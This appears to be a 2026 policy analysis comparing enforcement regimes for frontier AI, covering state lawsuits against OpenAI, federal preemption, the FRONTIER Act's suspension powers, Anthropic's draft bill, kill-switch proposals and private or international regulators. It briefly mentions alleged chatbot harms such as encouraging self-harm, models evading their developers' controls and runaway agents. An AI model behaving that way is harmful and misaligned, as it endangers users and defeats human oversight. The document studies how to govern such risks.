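On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued OpenAI. They claim it misled the public about ChatGPT's safety, and that the chatbot reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and encourages people to harm themselves or others. They want civil penalties and changes to the product, and some want OpenAI to delete data about children (Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026)). OpenAI responded that it had added protections for younger users and would keep improving them. No court has yet decided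 whether the claims are true.

Nine states brought similar cases against OpenAI within five months, although Diekmann's model of the volunteer's dilemma predicts that enforcers will leave a costly case to one another. The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* reports that eight of them filed separately in their own courts instead of joining one federal case. An attorney general who wins gets the credit, and the state gets any penalties, so leaving the work to a colleague is less attractive than in the model.

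Separate lawsuits make it likely that at least one state will win an order forcing a change to ChatGPT. If each of the nine lawsuits had an independent 20% chance of success, there would be an 87% chance that at least one succeeded. The true chance is probably lower because the cases rely on much of the same evidence, so a weakness in one may appear in all. If the allegations are wrong, separate lawsuits also raise the chance that at least one court will mistakenly rule against OpenAI.

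When nine states sue one lab, they also have fewer lawyers to investigate the others. In the five-lab example, two enforcers wasted a case when they prosecuted the same lab by chance, and the states may be duplicating work in a similar way. ChatGPT's large audience could justify much of the attention to OpenAI, and other labs can learn from the lawsuits without being sued, as the paper mills did from their neighbours' fines. But if the states had coordinated fully, a few could have sued OpenAI while the rest investigated its competitors.

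Penalties under state consumer laws could be far larger than under the frontier laws, because a court may treat each misled customer as a separate violation. At $5,000 each, 100,000 violations would cost $500 million. A consumer law with a small fine per violation can therefore deter more strongly than a frontier law with a $1 million maximum, at least for harms that reach many users.

Some of the demands go well beyond consumer protection. The states want courts to stop OpenAI from developing AI models that can improve themselves unless it can show that the models share human values. A lab does that research once, for every market, so a judge in one state could decide how OpenAI develops its models for the whole world. That judge would also have to decide what counts as proof, which researchers disagree about.

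### Washington's attempt to stop the states

The Trump administration has tried to keep states from writing their own AI rules. Preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, normally requires an act of Congress. The Senate rejected one attempt 99 to 1 in the summer of 2025, and supporters withdrew a second from a defence bill later that year.

Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. He said that developers need "a central source of approval", and that getting 50 approvals from 50 states would be impossible. Hendrix (2025), in *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*, describes its main instructions:

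- The Justice Department must create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department must list state laws it considers "onerous" and tie some broadband funding to a state's AI rules.
- The FTC must explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require AI models to change truthful answers.
- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national disclosure standard that would displace conflicting state laws.

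None of these steps repeals a state law. The task force has to persuade a judge, an FTC policy statement does not bind the courts, and a state can give up the money. State laws therefore remain enforceable until a court rules otherwise, as Mondaq's *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Law Update* (2026) advises companies.

The order gives the FTC two roles that are hard to combine. The agency is investigating the labs for harming consumers while helping to limit what other enforcers can require of them. A strict FTC could make up for weaker state enforcement, but one captured by the labs would fail to punish them and would also help stop the states from doing so.

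By June, there was no sign that the administration had withheld money from a state over its AI laws, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* (2026). States had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year, and Republicans had written some of them. The order seems to have had more influence through party loyalty. Some Republican leaders cited it when blocking bills, and a frontier AI bill in Utah failed after the White House opposed it.

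Colorado also replaced its broad AI law, which targeted discrimination in areas such as hiring and lending, with a narrower law on automated decisions. Companies had challenged the original law in court, along with other state AI laws. Federal pressure may have contributed to the change, but the governor had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it in 2024 (National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026)).

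State legislators are increasingly regulating companion chatbots. Two Democratic-run states passed laws on them in 2025. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) reports that six more Democratic states and eight Republican ones passed similar laws in the first half of 2026. The trend seems to have continued later in the year, judging by the title of a technology industry group's announcement, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026).

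The administration had said that it would not target state laws that protect children and consumers, so states are most active in those areas. The eight lawsuits against OpenAI fit this pattern. Rules against catastrophic risks are more exposed to a federal challenge, but Illinois passed its frontier law anyway.

### A model is trained once for every state

The best argument for one national enforcer is that a developer cannot train a separate model for each state. If California required developers to change how they train their models, people in Texas would get the changed models without having had a vote on the requirement. Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, told a congressional hearing that states cannot act as laboratories for policy when one or two large ones in effect set the rule for everyone. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier warned Congress about "parochial, unneighborly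 state laws" that slow AI development for the whole country.

This argument is persuasive for rules about training and for the ban on self-improving models that the eight states want, but weaker for rules about a finished product. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy without changing it elsewhere, and a lab could add an age check in only one state. Trump's concern about 50 approvals also doesn't apply to the three frontier laws, because none of them requires a state's approval before a lab releases a model.

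The number of conflicting rules is smaller than critics suggest. Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth*, a magazine article that defends state laws, counts 1,136 AI bills in 2025, of which 136 passed and only 26 regulated private companies' development or use of AI. A single badly designed law in a large state could still affect every user, so the total is a poor measure of the worst case.

States mainly argue that they can act when the federal government does not. The Kansas attorney general, Kris Kobach, said of federal legislation that "we are not going to hold our breath". States also try different approaches, which Congress can then compare. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this experimentation but warns that disagreements over definitions and scope have often held up legislation.

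Congress can separate the power to make rules from the power to punish violations, though both sides tend to treat them as one. Federal law on children's online privacy sets a national rule that both the FTC and state attorneys general can enforce. Under the same arrangement for frontier AI, a lab could train its model to one standard, and any of the 50 states could enforce that standard if the federal enforcer did nothing. Several states could still sue over the same violation, so the law would also need a set-off rule and perhaps a lead enforcer.

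State enforcement as a backup to federal enforcement would have done little for Anthropic in 2026. A state can sue a lab that the federal government has not punished, but it cannot lift a Pentagon ban or restore a model that the Commerce Department has ordered a company to restrict. A lab that believes a federal sanction is unjust has to go to court. In the Pentagon dispute, a judge temporarily blocked one designation within weeks, but the other was still in force in mid-November. In June, Anthropic got the restrictions on its models lifted in 19 days by accepting the government's terms.

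## How current laws and bills would assign the power

Several bills in Congress would replace this mixture of export controls, lawsuits and informal requests with a permanent system, but they differ on who should run it. The most detailed is the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte (R-California) introduced in July with Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts). Anthropic has shown legislators its own draft, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays a Politico report. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a third proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu (D-California) plans to promote.

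| Proposal | Who can sanction a lab | Sanction | Trigger | Who reviews it | Do others keep their powers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, ordinary violations | The US attorney general, or a state attorney general who opts in | Up to $1 million a day per violation | Breaking the Act's rules on safety plans, audits and reports | The court that hears the lawsuit | States can enforce the federal rules but lose some of their own |
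| FRONTIER Act, emergencies | The Secretary of Commerce | Suspension, with up to $10 million a day for defying it | An imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of over $1 billion in damage | A Commerce hearing, then a federal court in Washington | No other federal body can act on this ground |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge in Washington, if Commerce asks | Suspension | A similar risk, from a shorter list of causes | The judge decides before the suspension begins | Other federal agencies cannot suspend models, and some state laws lose force |
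| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security | Shutdown | Certain catastrophic incidents | Not reported | No restriction reported |

None of these had become law by early December 2026. Any bill that Congress has not passed by the end of its current term in January will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### Fines under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act covers any company that has trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and gives bigger companies more duties. A "large" developer has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI in the past three years. A "very large" one has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion.

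Large developers must publish a safety plan, follow it and hire an auditor every year to check that they did. A lab that promised in its plan to test for biological weapons risks and then skipped the tests would break federal law, even if it never lied about skipping them.

The fine is up to $1 million per violation, and each day of a violation counts separately. In the five-lab example, a lab gains $380 million a year by skipping its tests. A single violation that lasted all year would cost it at most $365 million, so even certain punishment would not quite deter it. If prosecutors could prove two such violations, the maximum would be $730 million, and a chance of punishment above 52% would be enough to deter the lab. A court could also order the lab to run the tests, which might matter more than the fine.

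A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules, and the US attorney general would sue labs that broke them. State attorneys general could sue under the same rules, usually after notifying federal officials. If the US attorney general sued over the same violation, the states would have to wait and could resume only if that case ended without a binding decision.

This resembles the arrangement supported by the earlier models, a lead enforcer with a backup. The backup is also somewhat independent politically. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won five more attorney general offices in November, in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, while Republicans still run the federal government.

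But the order of the lawsuits creates a loophole. A US attorney general who wanted to protect a lab could sue first and agree to a cheap settlement that a court made binding, which would probably end the states' cases. If the federal government stayed out, 20 states could each demand the maximum fine for the same violation. A set-off rule would help with both problems, because states could collect what the first settlement left unpaid, as long as the total didn't exceed the highest penalty.

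The size thresholds leave another gap. A lab that had spent $20 billion on AI but sold almost nothing would not count as large. It would have to report serious incidents but would not need a safety plan or an audit. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so the department could not extend the Act to smaller models that turned out to be dangerous.

### Forty-five days without a judge

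Fines are too slow for a model that might cause a disaster next week, so the Act also lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend one:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect at once. The lab normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the risk is too urgent.
2. The lab has 10 days to ask for a hearing. Commerce must then decide within 30 days, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
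3. The provisional order expires after 45 days at most. To continue the suspension, the Secretary must explain in writing why the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk and issue a final order. This lasts 90 days and is renewable if the Secretary makes a new finding.
4. The lab can challenge the final order in a federal court in Washington. The suspension continues in the meantime unless the judge pauses it.

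Violating an order would carry a fine of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to 10 years. The prison sentence may be the stronger threat, since a lab earning $10 million a day from a model could pay the fine out of its sales.

The Secretary could restrict development and internal use as well as public release. This would cover accidents during testing, which may fall outside the EU's law. A suspension would also cover modified copies of the model, so a lab could not avoid it by slightly retraining and renaming the model.

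Until Commerce issued a final order, courts could review a provisional one only on constitutional grounds. If Commerce let the provisional order expire, the lab would have no ordinary way to challenge it. Anthropic's suspension in June lasted 19 days, so under this Act it could have begun and ended without a judge considering whether it was justified. A lab losing $10 million a day could lose $450 million before it reached court.

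The Act would still have improved on what happened in June. Commerce would have to state the conditions for lifting the order, lift it once the lab met them, and send Congress a copy within three days. It could not issue a second provisional order for the same conduct unless the facts had materially changed. These rules would make it harder for Commerce to keep adding demands, although a lab that wanted its product back quickly might still agree to some informally.

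The Secretary might also fail to act, and the Act says that no other federal official, "including the President", can restrict a model on the grounds that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A captured Secretary could therefore block every federal suspension by doing nothing.

Lau and colleagues describe how Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company, on suspicion of smuggling AI chips. The case moved to the Justice Department after lawyers for Megaspeed's supplier, Nvidia, contacted the agents. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure, and Commerce placed trade restrictions on Megaspeed in November. The episode shows how closely Commerce deals with the industry it would supervise, though it does not prove capture.

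Supporters can reply that several federal agencies suspending models for their own reasons would be worse, as Anthropic's experience suggests. The exclusivity clause would only partly prevent that, because whether it applies depends on the government's reason for acting. It would probably not have blocked the Pentagon's ban, since the Pentagon called Anthropic an unreliable supplier and did not claim that Claude was about to cause a catastrophe. The clause also cannot stop a president from dismissing a Secretary who refuses to suspend a model.

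### Verifiers that can report a lab but not punish it

Very large developers would also need an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private assessor licensed by Commerce. The IVO would judge whether a developer's safety plan was good enough, whereas an auditor checks whether the developer followed it. The Act defines a good enough plan as one that makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

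The IVO would report to Commerce and the lab at the same time, at least every six months, so the lab could not hold back a bad report. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. It could also report violations to the US attorney general and to the states that had opted in, but it could not fine a lab or stop a release.

In the skipped-test case, this arrangement would supply evidence that nobody else has. Commerce might suspect the new model could help someone build a biological weapon, but without the test results it would struggle to show the risk was imminent. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment, and a lab that refused would face a daily fine. If the IVO then found the model dangerous, the Secretary would have grounds to suspend it.

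The sanctions are weaker when a lab is unsafe but there is no emergency. If the IVO says that a lab's security is inadequate and recommends changes, the lab has 14 days to describe what it will do. The IVO then gives its opinion of the lab's answer, and the public eventually sees an edited report. The Act sets no direct fine for rejecting the advice, although the Under Secretary could perhaps require corrective action through regulations.

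The biggest objection to IVOs is that each lab would choose and pay its own, as polluting plants in Gujarat chose and paid their own auditors before the experiment there. Commerce would check IVOs for conflicts of interest and could order a second assessment to check the first, similar to the repeat measurements in Gujarat. But unlike the experiment, the Act would not assign IVOs to labs at random or pay them from a common fund, and nobody knows whether repeat checks would work as well without those measures.

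The IVO's main reason to be honest would be to keep its licence, which Commerce would have to revoke if models the IVO had approved proved too dangerous. The IVO could keep the licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate solution. This protects a good IVO when a lab ignores its advice, but it may also encourage an IVO to list every weakness it can think of, which would make the serious ones harder to notice. Under the Act, victims of a catastrophe could sue an IVO only if they could prove wilful misconduct.

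Commerce could also delay the whole system by doing nothing, because labs would not have to hire an IVO until a year after the department licensed the first one able to take on the work.

Fathom, the nonprofit that developed this model of verification, supports the bill. It says it is funded by philanthropists and takes no donations from corporations, including frontier labs, so it stands to gain influence more than money. The companies that hope to become IVOs have a clearer financial interest, because the law would guarantee them very rich customers.

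### Whether stricter state laws would survive

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. States could still enforce general consumer laws, protect children and regulate how businesses use AI. The nine states could therefore continue much of their case against OpenAI, though probably not their demand to control how it develops its models.

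The federal Act would give states a stronger penalty. For a violation that lasts a year, California can currently fine a lab at most $1 million, while under the Act its attorney general could seek $365 million. In exchange, states could no longer write a stricter rule if the federal one proved too weak.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists Trahan and four other representatives, two from each party, as Obernolte's original co-sponsors. By mid-November the bill had 11 co-sponsors, according to Crowell & Moring. Obernolte says in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that the bill would protect Americans from catastrophes and give developers clear rules. Another sponsor, Scott Franklin of Florida, stresses that start-ups would avoid most of the duties.

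The labs would benefit from having fewer rules to follow, and so would other technology companies if the idea spread. Their trade group, CCIA, wants to preempt state AI laws in general, and claims this would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, an estimate that depends on CCIA's own assumptions. Because the figure covers all kinds of state AI laws, it is a poor measure of the value of replacing three fairly similar laws on frontier models.

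In June, Obernolte and Trahan released an earlier draft that would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Two technology trade groups supported that draft, but the leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI, including Lieu, said it could not even serve as a basis for discussion (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). The AFL-CIO, America's largest union federation, opposed any preemption of state power over AI (MeriTalk, *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*).

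A group of 203 state legislators from 42 states warned that technology companies would use the draft to challenge state laws in court. One of them was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose own frontier AI bill had failed after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

Trahan moved towards the states' position on 19 November, when her office released an outline that would make the federal rules a floor, so that states could keep or pass more protective laws but not weaker ones. The new version would also require labs to report more incidents and to disclose how they use AI to build better AI. She had not published the full text by the end of the month. Obernolte had not signed on, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without him.

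If federal law set only a floor, any state could still add a duty and punish labs that ignored it. Courts would have to decide which laws are more protective. Fiefia's bill gave large developers 15 days to report an incident, compared with 72 hours in the FRONTIER Act, so its deadline would clearly fall short. A state law that required less frequent but much deeper audits would be harder to judge.

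CCIA and its allies reasonably object that a floor would leave labs with many sets of rules, which matters most for rules about training. Congress could apply the floor to reports, audits and penalties but keep sole authority over training rules. Labs would then need one set of training methods, and states could still demand evidence that those methods were safe.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, but President Trump could veto a floor, and his administration has asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Overriding a veto would take two thirds of each chamber. The latest count from Lau and colleagues gives Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so they would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

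### Anthropic's draft

Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could not suspend a model itself and would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to do so. The draft explicitly bars every other federal agency and officer from imposing a suspension. The risk that justifies a suspension must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. The FRONTIER Act's list also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

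A suspension would therefore need both Commerce and the judge to agree. Suppose each would stop 70% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If they judged independently, together they would stop only 49% of dangerous models, but also only 1% of safe ones. In practice their mistakes would overlap, because the judge would rely heavily on the department's evidence.

That is a poor exchange if the danger is a catastrophe. American courts can act fast when they have to, and sometimes issue temporary orders within a day. But Commerce would need to persuade a non-specialist judge that a new kind of model posed an imminent danger, while the lab's lawyers and scientists argued the opposite. An intermediate arrangement would let Commerce suspend a model for perhaps five days and require a judge's approval for anything longer. This would preserve the department's speed and remove the 45-day gap in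 the FRONTIER Act.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in its own proposal. In June it lost two products without a hearing, whereas under this draft Commerce would first have had to convince a judge. The draft would override some state laws, including California's. CNA notes that in June the company wanted states to keep all their lawmaking power unless Congress passed a strong law. Its position therefore holds only if the draft is strong enough to replace the state laws.

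Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it went further than other labs had, but he considers it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The reported terms on verification also support his view. Evaluators would register with Commerce instead of obtaining a licence. Labs could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result, but an evaluator that wants another contract would still have a reason to please the lab.

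### Homeland Security, the NSA and private lawsuits

Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would give the power to Homeland Security and require companies to maintain a way to shut down their systems. This requirement could be useful whichever body ordered a shutdown, because a company that cannot quickly find and stop every copy of an agent cannot obey a suspension order. In 2026, OpenAI took two months to understand what its agents were doing.

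The Secretary could order a shutdown only after an AI system had caused a catastrophic incident. In the case of the skipped test, Homeland Security would have to wait until the model had helped someone cause serious harm. That condition protects labs from being shut down over speculative dangers, and it makes sense for a runaway agent whose damage grows every hour, since a shutdown would still prevent further harm. A shutdown would do little against a biological weapon, because the disease could keep spreading without the model.

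If Congress passed both bills as written, they could conflict. Under the FRONTIER Act, no other law allows a federal official to restrict a model because of a present or impending catastrophic risk, unless that law specifically mentions the Act's emergency powers. A lab could argue that this clause invalidated a shutdown order from Homeland Security. The sponsors could fix the conflict with one sentence, but they would first have to agree on whether to have two enforcers.

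The American AI Security Act would instead have the National Security Agency (NSA) review models before release. Reviewing them that early could prevent harms that no later sanction can undo, such as the publication of a dangerous model's weights. The NSA also knows far more about hacking than the Commerce Department does.

The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which has already tried to punish Anthropic for its views on military uses of AI. The NSA also exploits software flaws for intelligence work, so it might value a model's hacking skills as well as fear them. Its reasons would often be secret, which would make a wrong decision hard to challenge. The NSA could instead use its expertise to test models and report its findings to a civilian enforcer, which would decide the penalty.

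Some legislators would give power to people outside the executive branch. Crowell & Moring list two bills that would create new grounds for lawsuits over hacking by AI agents, one from Trahan and one from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy. If victims could bring these cases themselves, no official could drop them as a favour to a lab. But lawsuits usually come after the harm, and no lab could pay for the damage a catastrophe would cause.

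Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause all advanced AI development until Congress had created an agency to protect the public. Labs would have to wait for an enforcer, which reverses the usual order. Someone would still have to detect and punish secret training during the pause. A related bill that Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans would put criminal penalties on employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable safeguards. The threat of prison can deter people whose company could not pay for the damage, but it may also make them less willing to admit a mistake.

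### A FINRA for AI

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, backs an industry regulator modelled on FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers. He has developed the idea with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Such a body could pay market salaries from industry fees and update its tests without waiting for Congress. The established labs would gain influence over the tests and might also gain legal permission to cooperate on safety. Smaller competitors might have to pay for procedures designed around the biggest companies.

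The Cato Institute accepts that frontier AI poses real dangers, but considers a single private AI regulator modeled on FINRA a mistake. As proposed, it would write the tests, license auditors, inspect labs, judge violations and block releases. Cato doubts that the Constitution lets Congress give a private body so much power without close supervision, and expects that supervision to make it effectively a federal agency. Litigation over a private authority that regulates horse racing has raised similar constitutional objections.

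Cato would instead create several private evaluation bodies, each under an agency with expertise in its subject. One for cyber risks might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. A government testing centre would decide which models were covered and set a minimum standard for every evaluator. The private bodies could test models and recommend changes, but a federal agency would have to impose any penalty or suspension itself, or promptly review it before it took effect.

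Cato's plan separates inspecting from punishing more carefully than most. It suits a medical model with one main risk, but a general-purpose model would come under several bodies at once. If two of them each wrongly and independently objected to 10% of safe models, 19% of safe models would face at least one objection. A model that escaped its developer's control might also fall outside every existing agency's remit. Cato would leave such cases to the testing centre, which would have no power to punish anyone.

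Defenders of a single body can also point to the shortage of experts. Several evaluators would compete to hire the same few people, whereas a single evaluator could put its biologists and security engineers on the same inspection. This is a reason to have one inspectorate, whether or not it also holds the power to punish.

### Private regulators that compete

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, go further than the FRONTIER Act in their proposal for regulatory markets. The government would set the required results, such as a maximum acceptable level of risk. Labs would have to hire competing private regulators, which would work out how to achieve those results and would lose their licences if they failed.

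The small number of labs is a serious problem for this plan. If two regulators shared five labs, each would have two or three customers and would lose a third to half of its income if one left. Washington Mutual had a lenient regulator that depended on it for only 12–15% of its budget. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to remove regulators that get poor results, but the most important result is avoiding a catastrophe, and a lax regulator can do that for years by luck. The government would have to test some models itself to find out which regulators were careless.

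Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later advised the Trump White House on AI, proposed making private governance voluntary. A lab that joined a licensed private body and met its standards would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing its models. The sanction for leaving would be the loss of that protection instead of a fine.

The government's strongest sanction would be to revoke a private body's licence, which it could do if the body ignored violations. Every lab that belonged to the body would then lose its protection. Suppose three labs belong to one body, and each would lose $500 million if the licence were revoked. If one lab skips its tests and the body does nothing, revoking the licence costs the three labs $1.5 billion, of which $1 billion falls on the two that did nothing wrong.

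Revoking the private body's licence would end protection for all its member labs, which gives the innocent ones a strong reason to watch the body and each other. But once they believed the government was about to revoke the licence anyway, they would have little reason to keep running their own tests, since they would lose protection whether or not they complied. The government might also hesitate to punish every major lab for one lab's conduct, just as it would hesitate to suspend them all at once. The private body can avoid both problems by removing an offender's protection before the government has to act. Labs would also be safer from each other's misconduct if they belonged to different bodies, but they could then more easily choose a lenient one.

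California's SB 813, as State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have a defence against some lawsuits over injury or damage. This protection would attract labs that feared being sued, but it might also make it harder for victims to win compensation.

A voluntary scheme like this might survive even the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which targets state laws that impose obligations on developers, but a law requiring every lab to obtain certification would not.

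### International inspectors and the Security Council

American law can stop a foreign lab from releasing a dangerous model only by cutting the lab off from American customers or suppliers. Some proposals would therefore create an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world.

The IAEA itself can punish a country only by withdrawing its assistance or suspending the country's membership rights. For stronger sanctions, the agency's 35-member board reports the country to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto them.

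A veto in the UN Security Council can block sanctions, as happened with North Korea. The Council imposed sanctions after the country's first nuclear test in 2006 and tightened them several times. But in 2022 China and Russia vetoed another round, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the existing ones. An AI agency that relied on the Council for sanctions would face a worse version of this problem, because the leading frontier labs are in the United States and China, and either government could veto sanctions on its own companies.

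The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lifted UN sanctions and prevented permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing their return. If any participant in the agreement reported a serious violation, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the following month, although Russia and China disputed that this was lawful.

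An AI treaty could copy this arrangement by setting sanctions in advance that take effect automatically. That would turn an all-must-agree rule into something close to an any-one rule, with the usual risk that a hostile government would accuse a rival's labs without good reason. Requiring a finding from the inspectors before a government could start the process could reduce that risk. But the United States and China would first have to accept the treaty, and each would know that it was giving up its best protection, the ability to block sanctions.

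Countries can also punish a lab without the Council. Those that make advanced chips, or the machines that produce them, could refuse to supply a country that kept inspectors out. This would be a severe sanction against most countries, but not against the United States, where Nvidia and its main competitors design the chips. Other governments' best threat against American labs is to close their markets to them, as Italy briefly did to ChatGPT. An international agency with no power to punish could still make that threat more effective, because one published inspection report would give every country the same evidence without each having to investigate alone.
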